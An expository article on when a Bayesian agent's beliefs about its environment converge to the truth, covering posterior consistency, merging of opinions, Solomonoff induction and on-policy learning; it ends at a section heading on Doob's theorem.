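# When an exploring agent's model of its environment converges to the truth

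## The claim and the terms it uses

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of candidate models of its environment and a probability for each. It acts, observes what follows, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Statisticians have long known conditions under which such revision converges to the truth, but their classical results concern an observer who only watches. An agent that acts also influences which data it gets. For example, a doctor who never prescribes a certain drug gets no data on that drug, no matter how many patients the doctor treats.

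The claim is that if one of the candidate models is true and the agent explores enough, then with probability one its model converges to the true environment, or to an environment that the agent could not tell apart from the true one through any further experience. Versions of the claim appear in statistics, control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards). It also bears on the old question in epistemology of whether inquirers who start from different opinions must end in agreement if they see the same evidence. Whether the claim holds depends on the meanings of "model", "converges", "enough" and "tell apart", and these meanings vary between fields.

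### Histories, environments and policies

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. If the agent has a goal, the observation includes a reward $r_t$, here a number between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1 o_1 \ldots a_{t-1} o_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and observations before step $t$.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each action, given the history so far. An environment $\nu$ is a rule giving the probability $\nu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken. Because both rules may depend on the whole history, an environment can change over time, respond to an action a thousand steps later, or contain other agents who are themselves learning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*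 that once the other agents' policies are fixed, they become part of a "personal" environment that the remaining agent faces alone. Much of the literature works with narrower classes of environment. In a multi-armed bandit, the next reward depends only on the current action. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current action and the last observation, which serves as the state.

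A policy and an environment together determine how probable each history is:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(o_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

This is the probability that an infinite history begins with $h_{<t}$. Together, the probabilities for all finite beginnings determine a unique probability measure, also written $\nu^\pi$, on the set of infinite histories. The measure is defined on infinite histories because convergence is a property of an entire infinite sequence.

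The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment. As in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), "true" means only that the observations and rewards are actually sampled from $\mu$. Two different mechanisms count as the same environment if they give the same probabilities after every history.

### Prior, mixture and posterior

The model class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments to which the agent gives prior probability. Take it to be countable for now, with a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for each member and weights that sum to one. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture $\xi$, the average of all the candidates weighted by their current probabilities:

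$$\xi(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t).$$

After the observation arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights, which make up the posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}{\xi(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}.$$

An environment gains weight when it gave the actual observation a higher probability than the mixture did. The policy does not appear in the formula. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that one can compute the posterior with any policy that could have produced the history, because the policy's factors cancel. The policy affects the weights only through the observations it leads to, so the agent need not correct for having chosen its own data.

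Most of what follows uses the example of a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0, in both environment A and environment B. The right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and otherwise 0. With prior weights of 0.5 on each environment, the mixture assigns probability 0.5 to a reward from the right lever. If the agent pulls the right lever, the weight of A rises to 0.9 if there is a reward and falls to 0.1 if there isn't. Pulling the left lever changes neither weight.

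Two tools from probability theory do most of the work in the proofs. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the expected log ratio of the probabilities they give to the data, taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two predictions is never negative, and it is zero only if they agree. If A is the true environment, each pull of the right lever raises the log odds of A over B by $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$ on average, which is the KL divergence between the two environments' predictions for that lever. The average increase is zero for the left lever.

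A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Doob proved that a non-negative martingale converges with probability one. The weight of any one environment is a martingale if the observations come from the agent's own mixture. In the example, the weight of A starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance after a right pull, so its expected value is still 0.5.

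### Whether the truth is among the candidates

In their 1994 book on Bayesian theory, Bernardo and Smith divided modelling problems into three kinds according to how the true model relates to the list of candidates.

In the M-closed case, the true model is on the list. *Bayesian inference in the multi-model setting* explains that the name comes from the modeller having "closed off" the need to bring in new models. *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size* (Clarke, Clarke and Yu, 2013) describes the M-complete case as one where a true model exists and we can reason about it, but nobody can write it down because it is too complicated or some of its parts are unknown. In the M-open case, there is no true model even to imagine. The paper's example is the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters. A predictor might do better than chance at guessing the next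 letter, but it makes no sense to model the mechanism that produced the text.

Definitions of M-open vary. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, treat it more as a decision by the statistician than as a fact about the source of the data. The statistician is convinced that any explicit model of future data would be poor, and so reuses the observed data as a stand-in, for instance by cross-validation. The distinction between M-closed and M-complete is not sharp either. Clarke and colleagues point out that an M-complete problem becomes in effect M-closed if some candidate approximates the truth well enough.

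The convergence claim concerns the M-closed case, in which the true environment is one of the agent's candidate models. Learning theorists call this the realizable case, and statisticians call the model correctly specified. Game theorists say that the agent's beliefs have a "grain of truth", which is slightly stronger because it also requires the agent to give the truth positive weight. The assumption seldom holds literally. Vehtari and Ojanen give a computer simulation, where one of the candidates did generate the data, as one of the few clear instances. It is a separate and harder question whether an agent could ever satisfy the assumption for the world it lives in.

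### Why "equivalent" and not "true"

If the agent is in environment A and pulls only the left lever, the weight of A stays at 0.5 forever. The agent's predictions are exactly right at every step, yet it never learns anything about the right lever. A and B are on-policy equivalent for this agent, meaning that they give the same predictions for the actions its policy takes, though not for others. In symbols, $\mu^{\pi}(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) = \nu^{\pi}(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$ for the agent's policy $\pi$.

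The agent could close that gap by pulling the right lever a few times, but it cannot close every gap. Suppose the machine stands in one of two rooms, and the agent's first action is to choose a room, whose door then locks behind it. Two environments that differ only in the west room become indistinguishable to an agent that has gone east. They are fully equivalent from that history, meaning that $\mu^{\pi'}(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) = \nu^{\pi'}(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$ for every policy $\pi'$ the agent might now adopt. They are still not identical, because an agent that had gone west could have seen the difference. Identity requires the same probabilities after every history, including those that did not happen.

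Identity implies full equivalence from any history, and full equivalence implies on-policy equivalence. Neither implication runs backwards. The most that the claim can promise an agent in a world with locking doors is therefore full equivalence from wherever it now stands, and in the limit only approximately. For any number of steps $m$ and any plan $\alpha$ covering the next $m$ steps, the claim requires that

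$$\mu^{\alpha}(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) - \xi^{\alpha}(\cdot \mid h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with } \mu^{\pi}\text{-probability one.}$$

The plan $\alpha$ need not be one the agent will carry out. This differs from an on-policy result, where the same policy $\pi$ appears in all three places.

Exploration connects the two. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike's 2016 thesis) argues that an agent that explores enough sometimes takes every action, so every action is on-policy and on-policy learning covers them all. If the agent tries an action with probability $\varepsilon_t$, an error of size $\delta$ in its prediction for that action adds only about $\varepsilon_t \delta$ to the error in its on-policy predictions. When $\varepsilon_t$ is fixed, $\delta$ must go to zero as the on-policy predictions become accurate. But $\varepsilon_t$ has to shrink if the agent is to stop wasting effort,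 and then $\delta$ may not go to zero, so the proof has to show that exploration fades no faster than the uncertainty does.

### The posterior, the predictions and the reward

Three different quantities may converge, and theorems about one do not carry over to the others for free.

The posterior converges to the truth if the total weight on all other candidates goes to zero. When the candidates form a continuum, labeled by a parameter $\theta$, the weight outside any small ball around the true value $\theta^*$ must go to zero. Statisticians call this posterior consistency. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) separates two layers of randomness in the statement that the posterior almost surely concentrates around $\theta^*$. The posterior is random because it depends on random data, and it is also a probability distribution over $\theta$. "Almost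 surely" refers to the data, while "concentrates" describes the agent's own probabilities. The paper's convergence result relies on the model being correctly specified and also identifiable, which means that no other parameter value fits the population of data equally well.

Predictions can converge without any of this, as the agent at the left lever shows. The usual measure of the gap between predictions and the truth is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to any one event. The basic positive result is a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which Meulemans and colleagues restate for agents. If the true environment has positive prior weight, then under any policy $\pi$ the total variation distance between $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$, over the entire infinite future, goes to zero with $\mu^\pi$-probability one. The theorem doesn't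 require the environment to be stationary or the agent to be able to revisit old situations, but it is on-policy, meaning that it covers only predictions about what happens if the agent keeps following $\pi$.

Convergence over the entire infinite future is a stronger requirement than convergence over the next few steps. Consider an observer of a biased coin who starts with a uniform prior over the bias. The observer's forecast for the next toss, or the next ten, approaches the truth. But at every stage the observer gives probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly the true bias, when the true probability of this is one. Leike's thesis uses the term strong merging for convergence over the infinite future and weak merging for convergence over any fixed number of coming steps. Making good guesses is a weaker requirement still. If a coin lands heads one time in three, a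 forecaster who believes it is one time in four will call tails every time, as would someone who knew the truth.

As for reward, the standard yardstick is discounted value, the expected sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{i}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+i} \mid h_{<t}\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The expectation is under $\nu^{\pi}$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If predictions merge, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes correct: $V_{\xi}^{\pi} - V_{\mu}^{\pi} \to 0$. The policy can still be a poor one. An agent in environment A that always pulls left will correctly estimate its policy's value at 0.5 but miss the 0.9 that the right lever would bring. An agent can also act optimally without learning which environment it is in. If the right lever gave a reward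 with probability 0.1 or 0.3, an agent that always pulled left would earn the most possible but never learn which probability was correct.

### Senses of convergence

Let $X_t$ be the gap at step $t$ between the agent's posterior weight, prediction or value and the correct one. The gap goes to zero with probability one (or almost surely) if it does so on every infinite history except those in a set of probability zero. It goes to zero in probability if, for each $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that $X_t > \varepsilon$ goes to zero. It goes to zero on average over time (in Cesàro average) if $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} X_k \to 0$. It goes to zero in mean if its expected value goes to zero, which is equivalent to convergence in probability for gaps between 0 and 1.

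Suppose the gap at step $t$ is 1 with probability $1/t$ and 0 otherwise, independently at each step. The gap goes to zero in probability. But the sum of $1/t$ diverges, so with probability one the gap returns to 1 infinitely often, though ever more rarely. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the errors eventually stop with probability one. Convergence of the average over time is a weaker condition than convergence in probability. A gap of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 elsewhere, goes to zero on average even though the steps at which the agent will err are known in advance.

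Algorithms differ in which kind of convergence they achieve. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that repeatedly draws one environment from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. They prove that the agent's value converges to the optimal value in mean, but not almost surely. Cohen and colleagues obtain almost sure convergence with an agent that explores differently.

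The meaning of "with probability one" also depends on the measure. Under $\xi^\pi$ it expresses the agent's confidence that it will learn, while under $\mu^\pi$ it is a fact about what will happen. For a countable class, the first implies the second, because any event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under every environment with positive weight. In a continuum, each environment has weight zero, so this inference fails.

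### The conditions

Five conditions recur in the theorems, under various names and in various strengths.

- Membership in the class: the true environment is one of the candidates.
- Prior weight. In a countable class any positive weight will do, although a small one makes for slow learning. In a continuum, the condition that Schwartz gave in 1965, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts, is that every neighbourhood of the truth, as measured by KL divergence, has positive prior probability. Some results for exploring agents also require the prior to have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn.
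- Distinguishability. A wrong candidate must differ from the truth in its predictions for some course of action, and the differences must add up. If they shrink fast enough from one step to the next, even infinitely many observations may not settle the matter.
- Enough exploration. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) analyses an agent that weighs expected learning against expected success, and gives a threshold for the weight on learning. Below it the agent may go on repeating actions that look good in the short run and do nothing to reduce its uncertainty.
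- Recovery from mistakes. A Markov decision process is ergodic if, under any policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite, so that no error is final. Without some such property the agent may lock itself out of the evidence. It can then satisfy full equivalence from its current history in a hollow way, because none of the actions left to it would have different results in the environments it failed to separate.

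## An observer choosing among countably many hypotheses

In the simplest case, an observer takes no actions and only watches a sequence $o_1 o_2 \ldots$. The observer has a countable list of hypotheses about the sequence's source, each of which assigns a probability to every finite sequence. These hypotheses are environments whose observations do not depend on actions, so the formulas for the mixture and the posterior still apply with the actions left out. One hypothesis, $\mu$, is true, and its prior weight $w(\mu)$ is positive.

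Most results about this observer come from one inequality. The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, and $w(\mu)\,\mu$ is one of them. Therefore

$$\xi(o_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(o_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every sequence } o_{1:n}.$$

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1000, the observer assigns any sequence of data at least 1/1000 of its true probability, however long the sequence is. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) lists the assumptions that other convergence theorems make but that are unnecessary here, including independent observations, a source that doesn't change over time (stationarity), and identifiability.

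### The truth keeps some of its weight

By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the truth's posterior weight is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{w(\mu \mid o_{<t})} = \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\frac{\xi(o_{<t})}{\mu(o_{<t})}.$$

The observations come from $\mu$, so the expected value of this quantity after one more observation is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[z_{t+1} \mid o_{<t}] = \sum_{o_t} \mu(o_t \mid o_{<t})\; z_t\,\frac{\xi(o_t \mid o_{<t})}{\mu(o_t \mid o_{<t})} = z_t \sum_{o_t} \xi(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = z_t.$$

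In the sum that gives the expected next value of $z_t$, the true probabilities cancel and the mixture's probabilities sum to one. So $z_t$ is a non-negative martingale under the true measure, and by Doob's theorem it converges to a finite limit with probability one. Since $z_t$ is the inverse of the weight, the weight then stays above zero. Cohen and colleagues use this argument as a lemma for their result about exploring agents. The argument has a small gap when $\mu$ excludes an observation that another hypothesis allows, because the sum leaves that observation out and comes to less than $z_t$. The sequence is then a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present one, and Doob's theorem covers non-negative supermartingales too.

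Suppose the observer thinks a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.6, and gives each hypothesis a weight of 0.5. The coin is in fact fair. Heads would lower the weight of the fair coin to 0.455, and tails would raise it to 0.556. The inverses of these two weights are 2.2 and 1.8, which average 2, the inverse of the weight before the toss. The weight rises slightly on average, to 0.505.

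Chance observations can lower the weight the observer gives the truth, but they seldom lower it by a large factor. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a non-negative martingale ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. So if the truth starts with a weight of 1/1000, the chance that its weight ever falls to 1/100,000 is at most one percent.

The weight of the true hypothesis converges to a positive limit, but that limit may be less than one, with the remaining weight staying on other hypotheses.

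### A limit on the total error

The same inequality limits how badly the observer can predict. Taking logarithms and averaging under the truth gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln \frac{\mu(o_{1:n})}{\xi(o_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the truth and the mixture over the first $n$ observations. The probability of a sequence is a product of one-step predictions, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

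$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid o_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid o_{<t})\big)\Big] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The right side does not depend on $n$, so the bound holds for all time. For a prior weight of 1/1000, the expected total is at most 6.9. A prior weight of one in a million only doubles the bound, to 13.8.

A sum of non-negative terms that has a finite expectation is finite with probability one, and the terms of a finite sum go to zero. So the KL divergence between the true prediction and the observer's prediction goes to zero with probability one. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the difference between the predicted and true probabilities also goes to zero. The same inequality implies that a forecast that is off by more than 0.1 has a KL divergence of at least 0.02,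 so an observer who starts with probability 1/1000 on the truth will make at most 345 such forecasts on average. The bound does not limit when they occur, because two hypotheses may agree for a million steps before their predictions differ.

Hutter explains the logarithm with hypotheses that each predict one definite sequence. The observer guesses the next symbol by a weighted majority vote. After each wrong guess, the observer can discard hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never discarded, so the remaining weight can't fall below its initial weight of 1/1000. That allows at most nine halvings, so the observer makes at most nine mistakes.

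For forecasts of the next $h$ observations, each one-step error counts up to $h$ times, so the bound becomes $h \ln(1/w(\mu))$. This bound is useless when $h$ is infinite, so forecasts of the whole future need a different theorem.

A version of the bound holds even if the truth is missing from the list. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that the expected total squared error in the predicted probabilities is at most

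$$\min_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} \left\{ \ln\frac{1}{w(\rho)} + \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \right\},$$

where the KL divergence covers the whole period of prediction. The observer does nearly as well as the best hypothesis on the list, after a fixed charge for not knowing which one it is. An observer who goes on predicting badly can therefore infer that the list contains no good hypothesis.

### Forecasts of the whole future

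An observer who has seen many ravens, all of them black, may come to expect that the next one will be black too. This one-step convergence does not guarantee that the observer will become confident that all ravens are black, because that hypothesis is about infinitely many observations, and small doubts about each future raven could add up to a large doubt about all of them.

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem does, and its condition is weaker than positive prior weight. A measure $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to a measure $Q$ if every event that has probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. If $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\xi$, then

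$$d_t = \sup_A \big|\mu(A \mid o_{<t}) - \xi(A \mid o_{<t})\big| \to 0 \quad \text{with } \mu\text{-probability one.}$$

Here $d_t$ is the total variation distance over the whole future. A Bayesian observer with a countable list of hypotheses always meets the condition, because $\xi(A) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(A)$ for every event $A$. So if $\mu$ gives probability one to all ravens being black, the observer's probability for that proposition goes to one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this example to show how finite data can support a belief about an infinite set.

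QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, goes through a proof for the general case. It becomes shorter for a countable list. Let $W_t$ be the truth's posterior weight before step $t$ and $W_\infty$ its limit. For an entire infinite sequence, the ratio of its true probability density to the observer's is $W_\infty / w(\mu)$, and after conditioning on the first $t-1$ observations it is $W_\infty / W_t$. The total variation distance is half the average gap between such a ratio and 1, so

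$$d_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\,|W_\infty - W_t| \;\big|\; o_{<t}\big]}{2\,W_t}.$$

The error in the observer's forecast of the whole future is half the proportion by which the observer still expects the weight of the true hypothesis to change.

By the martingale argument, the denominator has a positive limit. For the numerator, let $S_m$ be the largest gap between $W_\infty$ and any $W_k$ with $k \ge m$, which is at most 1. Once $t \ge m$, the numerator is at most the observer's current expectation of $S_m$. By a theorem of Lévy's, this expectation converges to $S_m$ as the data come in, and $S_m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows because $W_t$ converges. The numerator therefore goes to zero. This holds with $\xi$-probability one, and so with $\mu$-probability one by absolute continuity.

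Unlike the one-step result, the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Hutter's example has two hypotheses, one that predicts ones forever and another that predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros forever. An observer who gives them equal prior weight learns nothing in the first $n$ steps and, throughout those steps, assigns probability 0.5 to a zero ever appearing. $n$ can be arbitrarily large without changing the prior weights.

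Merging can also be slow in less contrived cases. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin, with opposed priors over a continuum of possible biases. Their forecasts for the next toss start at 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 tosses they differ by about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) gives a proof for observers who assign every finite sequence positive probability. If absolute continuity fails, there are events $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ whose probability goes to zero under $\xi$ but stays above some $\alpha > 0$ under $\mu$. If the forecasts still merged, then at some step $t$ they would nearly agree about every event, after all but a small fraction of histories. After each such history, the observer's probability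 for $E_n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the true probability would have to become small too. Averaging over all histories would then give $\mu(E_n) < \alpha$ for large $n$, which is a contradiction.

The theorem's implications for the world depend on what $\mu$ stands for. Blackwell and Dubins were Bayesians, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on a Bayesian reading their result concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. One forecaster is certain that a second will come to agree, but the first could be wrong. In the M-closed case, $\mu$ is the actual source of the data, so there is no such risk.

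### What becomes of the wrong hypotheses

The results so far concern the mixture, but the claim about convergence to the truth, or to something that no further experience could tell apart from it, concerns the individual hypotheses. Hutter proves that for any hypothesis $\nu$, with $\mu$-probability one, either the likelihood ratio $\nu(o_{1:n})/\mu(o_{1:n})$ goes to zero, in which case $\nu$ loses all its weight, or $\nu$'s forecasts of the whole future merge with the true ones.

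The proof considers only the sequences on which the ratio has a positive limit. The true measure, conditioned on that set, is absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to $\nu$ alone. By the same theorem, the conditioned measure also merges with $\mu$, so the conditioning makes no difference in the limit. Each hypothesis has an exceptional set of probability zero, and the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. So for a passive observer with a countable list of hypotheses, with probability one, the predictions of every hypothesis whose weight does not go to zero converge to those of the true measure.

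The fair coin and the 0.6 coin show the first alternative. If the coin is fair, heads lowers the log odds in favor of the fair coin by $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.182$ and tails raises them by $\ln 1.25 \approx 0.223$. The expected change per toss is

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} = -\tfrac12 \ln 0.96 \approx 0.0204.$$

After 500 tosses the expected log odds have grown by 10.2, which corresponds to odds of about 27,000 to 1 for the fair coin. The standard deviation is about 4.5, and in about one percent of runs the 0.6 coin still looks better. By the law of large numbers, the average change per toss converges to 0.0204, so the log odds go to infinity and the weight of the fair coin goes to one. Any finite sequence is possible under either coin, but an infinite sequence distinguishes them with certainty, because the frequency of heads converges to 0.5 under the fair coin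 and to 0.6 under the other.

For the second alternative, replace the 0.6 coin by one whose probability of heads at toss $t$ is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(t+1)}.$$

It starts at 0.75, then 0.667, then 0.625, and by toss 99 it has come down to 0.505. Kakutani proved in 1948 that for independent observations there is no middle ground. Suppose that at each step two hypotheses allow the same outcomes. Then either they agree about which events have probability zero, or some event has probability one under one of them and zero under the other. They agree exactly when the sum

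$$\sum_{t} \Big(1 - \sum_{o} \sqrt{\mu_t(o)\,\nu_t(o)}\Big)$$

is finite, where $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ are the two predictions for step $t$. For the fair coin and the drifting coin, the term for toss $t$ is about $1/(8(t+1)^2)$, and these terms have a finite sum. So the tosses never rule out either coin, even after infinitely many of them.

One can work out exactly how little the observer learns. If the coin is fair, the expected log odds in its favor grow over the whole infinite sequence by

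$$-\frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \ln\!\Big(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\Big) = \frac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35.$$

The comparison with the 0.6 coin yields as much in 17 tosses. The weight of the fair coin converges to a limit strictly between zero and one, and the limit depends on luck, mostly in the first few tosses, when the two coins still differ noticeably. The observer cannot tell which coin it is, but this matters less and less because the forecasts merge. After 100 tosses, the two hypotheses differ by less than 0.05 in the probability they give to any event involving later tosses.

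The example also shows that the bound on total error must be read as a bound on squared differences in probability or on KL divergence, not on absolute differences. At toss $t$, the observer's forecast differs from the truth by the drifting coin's weight divided by $2(t+1)$. These differences go to zero, but their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, as is the total KL divergence. Hutter's introduction states the bound for absolute differences, which cannot be right.

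Whether the tosses separate the two coins depends on how fast the bias fades. Suppose the probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{t+1}}$. The bias still goes to zero, but Kakutani's sum is now infinite, so the tosses separate the two coins with probability one, but slowly. If the coin is fair, the expected log odds grow by $\tfrac12 \ln(n+1)$ over $n$ tosses, so the observer needs about 730 million tosses to reach the 10.2 that the 0.6 coin yields in 500.

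Hutter shows that, in general, we cannot group hypotheses in advance into classes that no data could separate and ask only that the observer find the right class. Suppose two hypotheses give the first observation the same probabilities. If it is a one, they make identical predictions from then on, but if it is a zero, they predict flips of coins with different biases. Whether the observer can ever tell them apart depends on the first observation, so no grouping made beforehand can be right for every sequence.

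### All computable hypotheses

A countable list can be very long. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the definition that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer prints a sequence beginning with $x$ if it reads fair coin flips as its program:

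$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is the computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. The sum leaves out any program that extends one already counted.

Equivalently, $M$ is a mixture that gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Each extra bit of description halves the prior weight, so the prior favors simple hypotheses without excluding complicated ones.

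With these weights, the bound on the total error becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$. A source that takes 1000 bits to describe has a prior weight of about $2^{-1000}$, but the expected total KL divergence is still at most about 693 nats. If the source is a program that prints a single sequence, the observer's best guess is wrong at most as many times as the program has bits, because each wrong guess at least halves the probability that $M$ assigns to the data. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also applies, so the observer's forecasts of the whole future merge with those of any computable source.

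*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that on a computable sequence, the observer's uncertainty about the next symbol goes to zero more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. Although the observer makes few errors, no one can calculate when they will end.

Switching from one universal computer to another changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. The limit theorems hold for every universal computer, but the constant can be enormous, so no guarantee about performance at a given time holds for all of them.

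Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities that $M$ gives to the possible next symbols sum to less than one. Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling them at each step to sum to one. Rescaling only increases the probability of each sequence, so the basic inequality still holds.

A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute $M$. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute $M$, another program could print a sequence $z$ of zeros and ones by always choosing a next symbol to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half. Then $M(z_{1:t}) \le 2^{-t}$. But $z$ would be a computable sequence, so $M(z_{1:t})$ would have to stay above some fixed positive number, which contradicts that bound for large $t$. A program can produce estimates that converge to $M$'s predictions, but it can't compute how close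 each estimate is.

A coin whose probability of heads cannot be computed by any program is not on the list, so it has no positive prior weight. Like the observer with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, $M$ gives probability zero to the exact long-run frequency of heads, so its forecasts of the whole future do not merge with the true probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the forecasts for the next toss still become accurate on average over time, because the list includes coins with computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

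### An agent in place of the observer

Now suppose that the observations depend on actions. Fix any policy $\pi$ and compare the measures $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ over whole histories. The factors for the agent's choices cancel, as they do in the posterior:

$$\frac{\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:n})}{\mu^{\pi}(h_{1:n})} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\xi(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}{\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)} \;\ge\; w(\mu).$$

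This is the inequality for the passive observer again, with histories in place of sequences of observations. The proofs used nothing else about the source except Bayes' rule, so they carry over line by line. With $\mu^\pi$-probability one, the weight of the true environment stays above zero, which is the form in which Cohen and colleagues state their lemma. The expected total error is again at most the log of the inverse prior weight:

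$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid h_{<t}, a_t) \,\big\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid h_{<t}, a_t)\big)\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The actions add nothing to the sum, because the agent knows its own policy. Veness and colleagues prove their version for an arbitrary fixed sequence of actions. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, applied to $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$, implies that whatever policy the agent follows, its predictions of the whole future under that policy converge to the true probabilities.

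The policy $\pi$ may be random or foolish, and it may depend on the posterior, as when an agent plans with what it has learned so far. The agent may be unable to undo some changes to the environment, such as a door locking behind it. But the result is on-policy, so forecasts for actions that $\pi$ does not take may still be badly wrong.

In the example of the two levers, the agent gives environments A and B a weight of 0.5 each, so its expected total error is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If A is true, the agent's first prediction for the right lever is 0.5, while the true probability is 0.9. Pulling that lever adds a KL divergence of 0.37 to the total error, which is more than half of the bound. An agent that always pulls the left lever makes no error.

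Hutter's lemma carries over in the same way. With $\mu^\pi$-probability one, every environment in the model class either loses all its weight in the limit or becomes on-policy equivalent to the true one in the limit. For an agent that pulls only the left lever, B is on-policy equivalent to the true environment from the start.

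## An observer facing a continuum of hypotheses

Suppose an observer knows that a coin has a fixed bias but not what the bias is, so there is one hypothesis for every number between 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives each interval of biases a probability equal to its length, so each individual bias has probability zero. The observer can still update by Bayes' rule, using a density instead of a list of weights. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecast for heads is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which converges to the true bias by the law of large numbers.

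The proof for a countable list fails even in this easy case. It starts from the inequality $\xi \ge w(\mu)\,\mu$, which reduces to $\xi \ge 0$ when $w(\mu) = 0$. The inverse of the truth's weight, which served as the martingale, is infinite from the start, and so is the bound $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ on the total error. The total error itself also grows without limit. If the coin is fair, the expected KL divergence over $n$ tosses is about $\tfrac12 \ln n - 0.73$, or 2.7 after a thousand tosses and 6.2 after a million.

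Joseph Doob (1949) and Lorraine Schwartz (1965) handled the zero weight differently. Doob averaged over all the truths that the prior allows, while Schwartz used the prior probability of a small neighbourhood of the truth.

### Doob's theorem

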